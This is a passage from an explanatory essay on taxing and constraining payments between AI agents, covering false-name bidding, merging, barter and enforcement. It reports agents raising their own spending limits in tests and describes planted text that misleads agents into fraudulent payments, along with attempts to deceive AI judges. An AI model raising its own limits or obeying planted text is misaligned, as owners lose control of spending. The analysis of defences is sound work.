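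2. Now replace Ann and Carl with Dan, who values each good at $10. He could pose as both of them and pay about $8. To make that pointless, the auction can't charge him more than $8 under his own name.
3. Finally, suppose each good is worth only $6 to Dan. Bea should win, since $14 is more than $12. But if Dan claims that each is worth $10, he gets both for at most $8 and gains at least $4 by lying.

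Preventing bidders from gaining by using false names has allowed them to gain by misstating their values. However, Yokoo and colleagues also showed that the standard auction is safe from false-name bidding if each extra good is worth less to bidders who already have others, as with identical hours of computing. The problem arises when goods are worth more together, such as a dataset and the computing time to process it.

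A seller of such goods could sell everything as one lot to the highest bidder. Bidders would gain nothing from using false names, but the winner may have no use for half the lot. Conitzer and Yokoo cite a later proof that, under certain conditions, no false-name-proof auction does much better than this in the worst case.

The same problem arises in hiring, which matters for agents that buy work from chains of other agents. A supplier who owns several parts of a job can pretend that they belong to different firms and collect a margin on each. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) finds that the worst-case overpayment under any rule that prevents this grows exponentially with the number of parts on offer. Typical overpayments may be much smaller, but for complicated jobs it may still be cheaper to verify who the suppliers are than to use such a rule.

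### Merging and barter

Owners can also avoid a tax on exchanges between agents by having one agent do two agents' jobs, or by having two of their own agents pass work to each other without payment.

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as those of finding a supplier and agreeing on terms. A firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it. Coase noted that a sales tax applies to the purchase but not to the same work done inside the firm, so it gives firms a reason to grow.

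The Rotterdam consultant's agent pays another agent $6 for charts. If drawing them itself would cost $6.20, buying them is cheaper. A 5 percent tax would raise the price to $6.30, so the agent would draw its own. The government would collect nothing, and the charts would cost 20 cents more than they would without the tax.

The tax could concentrate the market. It builds up along a chain of independent specialists but not inside one company, so the specialists have a reason to sell their businesses to a company that does every step itself. Coase argued that the cost of managing a larger organisation limits its growth. If software can coordinate a thousand agents as easily as ten, that limit is weak, and even a small tax could shift much of the trade to a few large companies. But agents also make it cheaper to find and bargain with outsiders. None of the simulations described earlier let agents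 merge, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

A transaction tax could lose much of its apparent base. Of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined, 21 percent went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop, and another 64 percent stayed within groups of linked wallets. The owners could stop most of these payments without giving up any trade with outsiders. The payments totaled $44.1 million, so a 5 percent tax would seem to raise $2.2 million, but it would raise at most $1 million without the closed loops and self-payments. Only $188,000 demonstrably reached a service that Ling and colleagues could name, and the tax on that would be about $9,400.

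Much of the circular traffic probably exists because it costs its owners almost nothing. The companies that relay x402 payments cover the network fees, which are about a quarter of a cent per payment. Charging the payer a fixed fee of even one cent would give owners a reason to stop and make the remaining figures more accurate.

For a tax meant to raise revenue, the value added tax described earlier removes the incentive to merge. A corrective tax on a harmful act, such as a fee for every query to a public database, costs the same whether a hired specialist or an agent inside a large firm sends the query. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest taxing excessive accumulation of computing power. But a tax on size again rewards splitting, because a large owner can pose as fifty small ones, so it would work only if ownership were verified.

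Payment in kind is harder to catch. The chart agent might accept freight data instead of $6, and because no money would move, neither the tax nor the wallet's rules would apply. Barter is rare among people because each side has to want what the other offers, but agents could search thousands of partners or arrange three-way swaps. Agents can also offset debts. If two agents owe each other $8 and $6 and settle only the difference, a 5 percent tax on payments yields 10 cents instead of 70.

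A tax office could value the freight data at its market price, as it might for any other barter, but a dataset made for one customer has no obvious price. A fixed charge per exchange would avoid the need for a valuation. Either way, the office needs a record of the exchange. The tamper-proof log of agents' actions that Tomašev and colleagues recommend would provide one, but it would also reveal a great deal about each owner's business to anyone who can read it.

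### Payments within the rules

A wallet can check the payee and the amount, but not whether the owner would have wanted the payment. Tomašev and colleagues describe attackers who plant misleading text in a web page or shared database. An agent that trusts the text may authorise a fraudulent payment. A list of allowed payees stops payments to strangers, but if the list includes a large marketplace, it may allow payments to any seller there.

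An approved supplier can also overcharge by small amounts without exceeding the consultant's limits of $10 per payment and $50 a day. An overcharge of $3 a day adds up to $1,095 in a year. A yearly limit for each supplier would help, although the consultant would have to predict how much data the agent will need.

Sometimes the victims are outsiders. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), a study of a live market of agents, looks for patterns such as the pump-and-dump, in which a trader buys up an asset, promotes it, and sells to the buyers this attracts. Each purchase, message and sale may pass its own check, so a monitor can detect the scheme only by storing payments and messages and comparing them over time. This costs more than checking single payments, intrudes on private conversations, and will sometimes flag an honest trader who recommended an asset and later sold it.

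Tomašev and colleagues propose withholding payment for work until a program confirms that the result meets the terms. Simple software can't judge a freight report, so an AI judge would do it. This would protect the buyer from paying for an empty file, but an attacker can try to deceive the judge too, as the researchers acknowledge. Running the judge also costs money, which may be worth spending on a $40 report but hardly on a 10-cent port record.

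### Who can change the limit

An agent could also get past a limit by having it raised. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cornell Tech and Yale, found in controlled tests that nine of ten models raised their own spending limit at least once. An agent must therefore be denied the power to change its cap as well as access to the software that enforces it.

Breckenridge and colleagues prove that if an agent controls the owner's computer, approval is secure only when it passes through a trusted device that the agent can't control. This requirement makes raising a limit slower because the owner needs a separate device and has to be available, so an agent with an urgent job may miss its deadline. Owners may also be tempted to let the agent handle the approvals, which would remove the protection.

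*AgentCity* applies the same principle to a whole market. Agents may write the rules for individual tasks, including budgets and deadlines, but they cannot change the base rules. People set the minimum deposits and the thresholds for freezing an agent.

A tax needs stronger protection than a budget cap because both the agent and its owner have a reason to avoid it. An owner who runs the wallet software can delete the code that deducts the tax, so someone neither the agent nor the owner controls has to collect it.

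### Enforcement across platforms and countries

Ling and colleagues identified only 30 companies that relay x402 payments on Base, one of them dominant, so a government could collect the tax on most of those payments by requiring a few companies to withhold it. But anyone can start a relay service, and no official register of them exists. Each company also has records only of its own customers, so an owner with wallets at three companies gets three exemptions unless the companies pool their records. The agent registries have the same gap, since an agent can list its identities on other blockchains but nobody verifies the list.

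A national authority could compel companies to share records, but only within its own jurisdiction. Share trading moved from Stockholm to London to escape a tax, and an agent can move more easily than a stockbroker. Owners who run models on their own machines have no provider that could report them. Because customers are harder to move, a tax based on the customer's location is harder to escape. A consultant's agent that sells to a coffee importer can't avoid such a tax by running on a server in another country, although the authority still has to learn about the sale.

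Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements that leave no safe haven for misaligned agents, possibly with inspections to verify compliance. They leave open whether agent markets should cross borders freely or remain within national economies. Companies that insure against damage done by agents could act without a treaty. They can require verified ownership and spending controls wherever an agent's owner lives, and customers can refuse to deal with uninsured agents. But insurers would have little reason to collect a tax or to prevent harm for which nobody can claim compensation.

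A single worldwide register of owners, deposits and totals would make splitting hardest, but whoever controlled it could exclude competitors or switch off the safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture and consider it an unresolved tension in their design. Several independent registers would reduce the risk, but an owner could then split agents between them.
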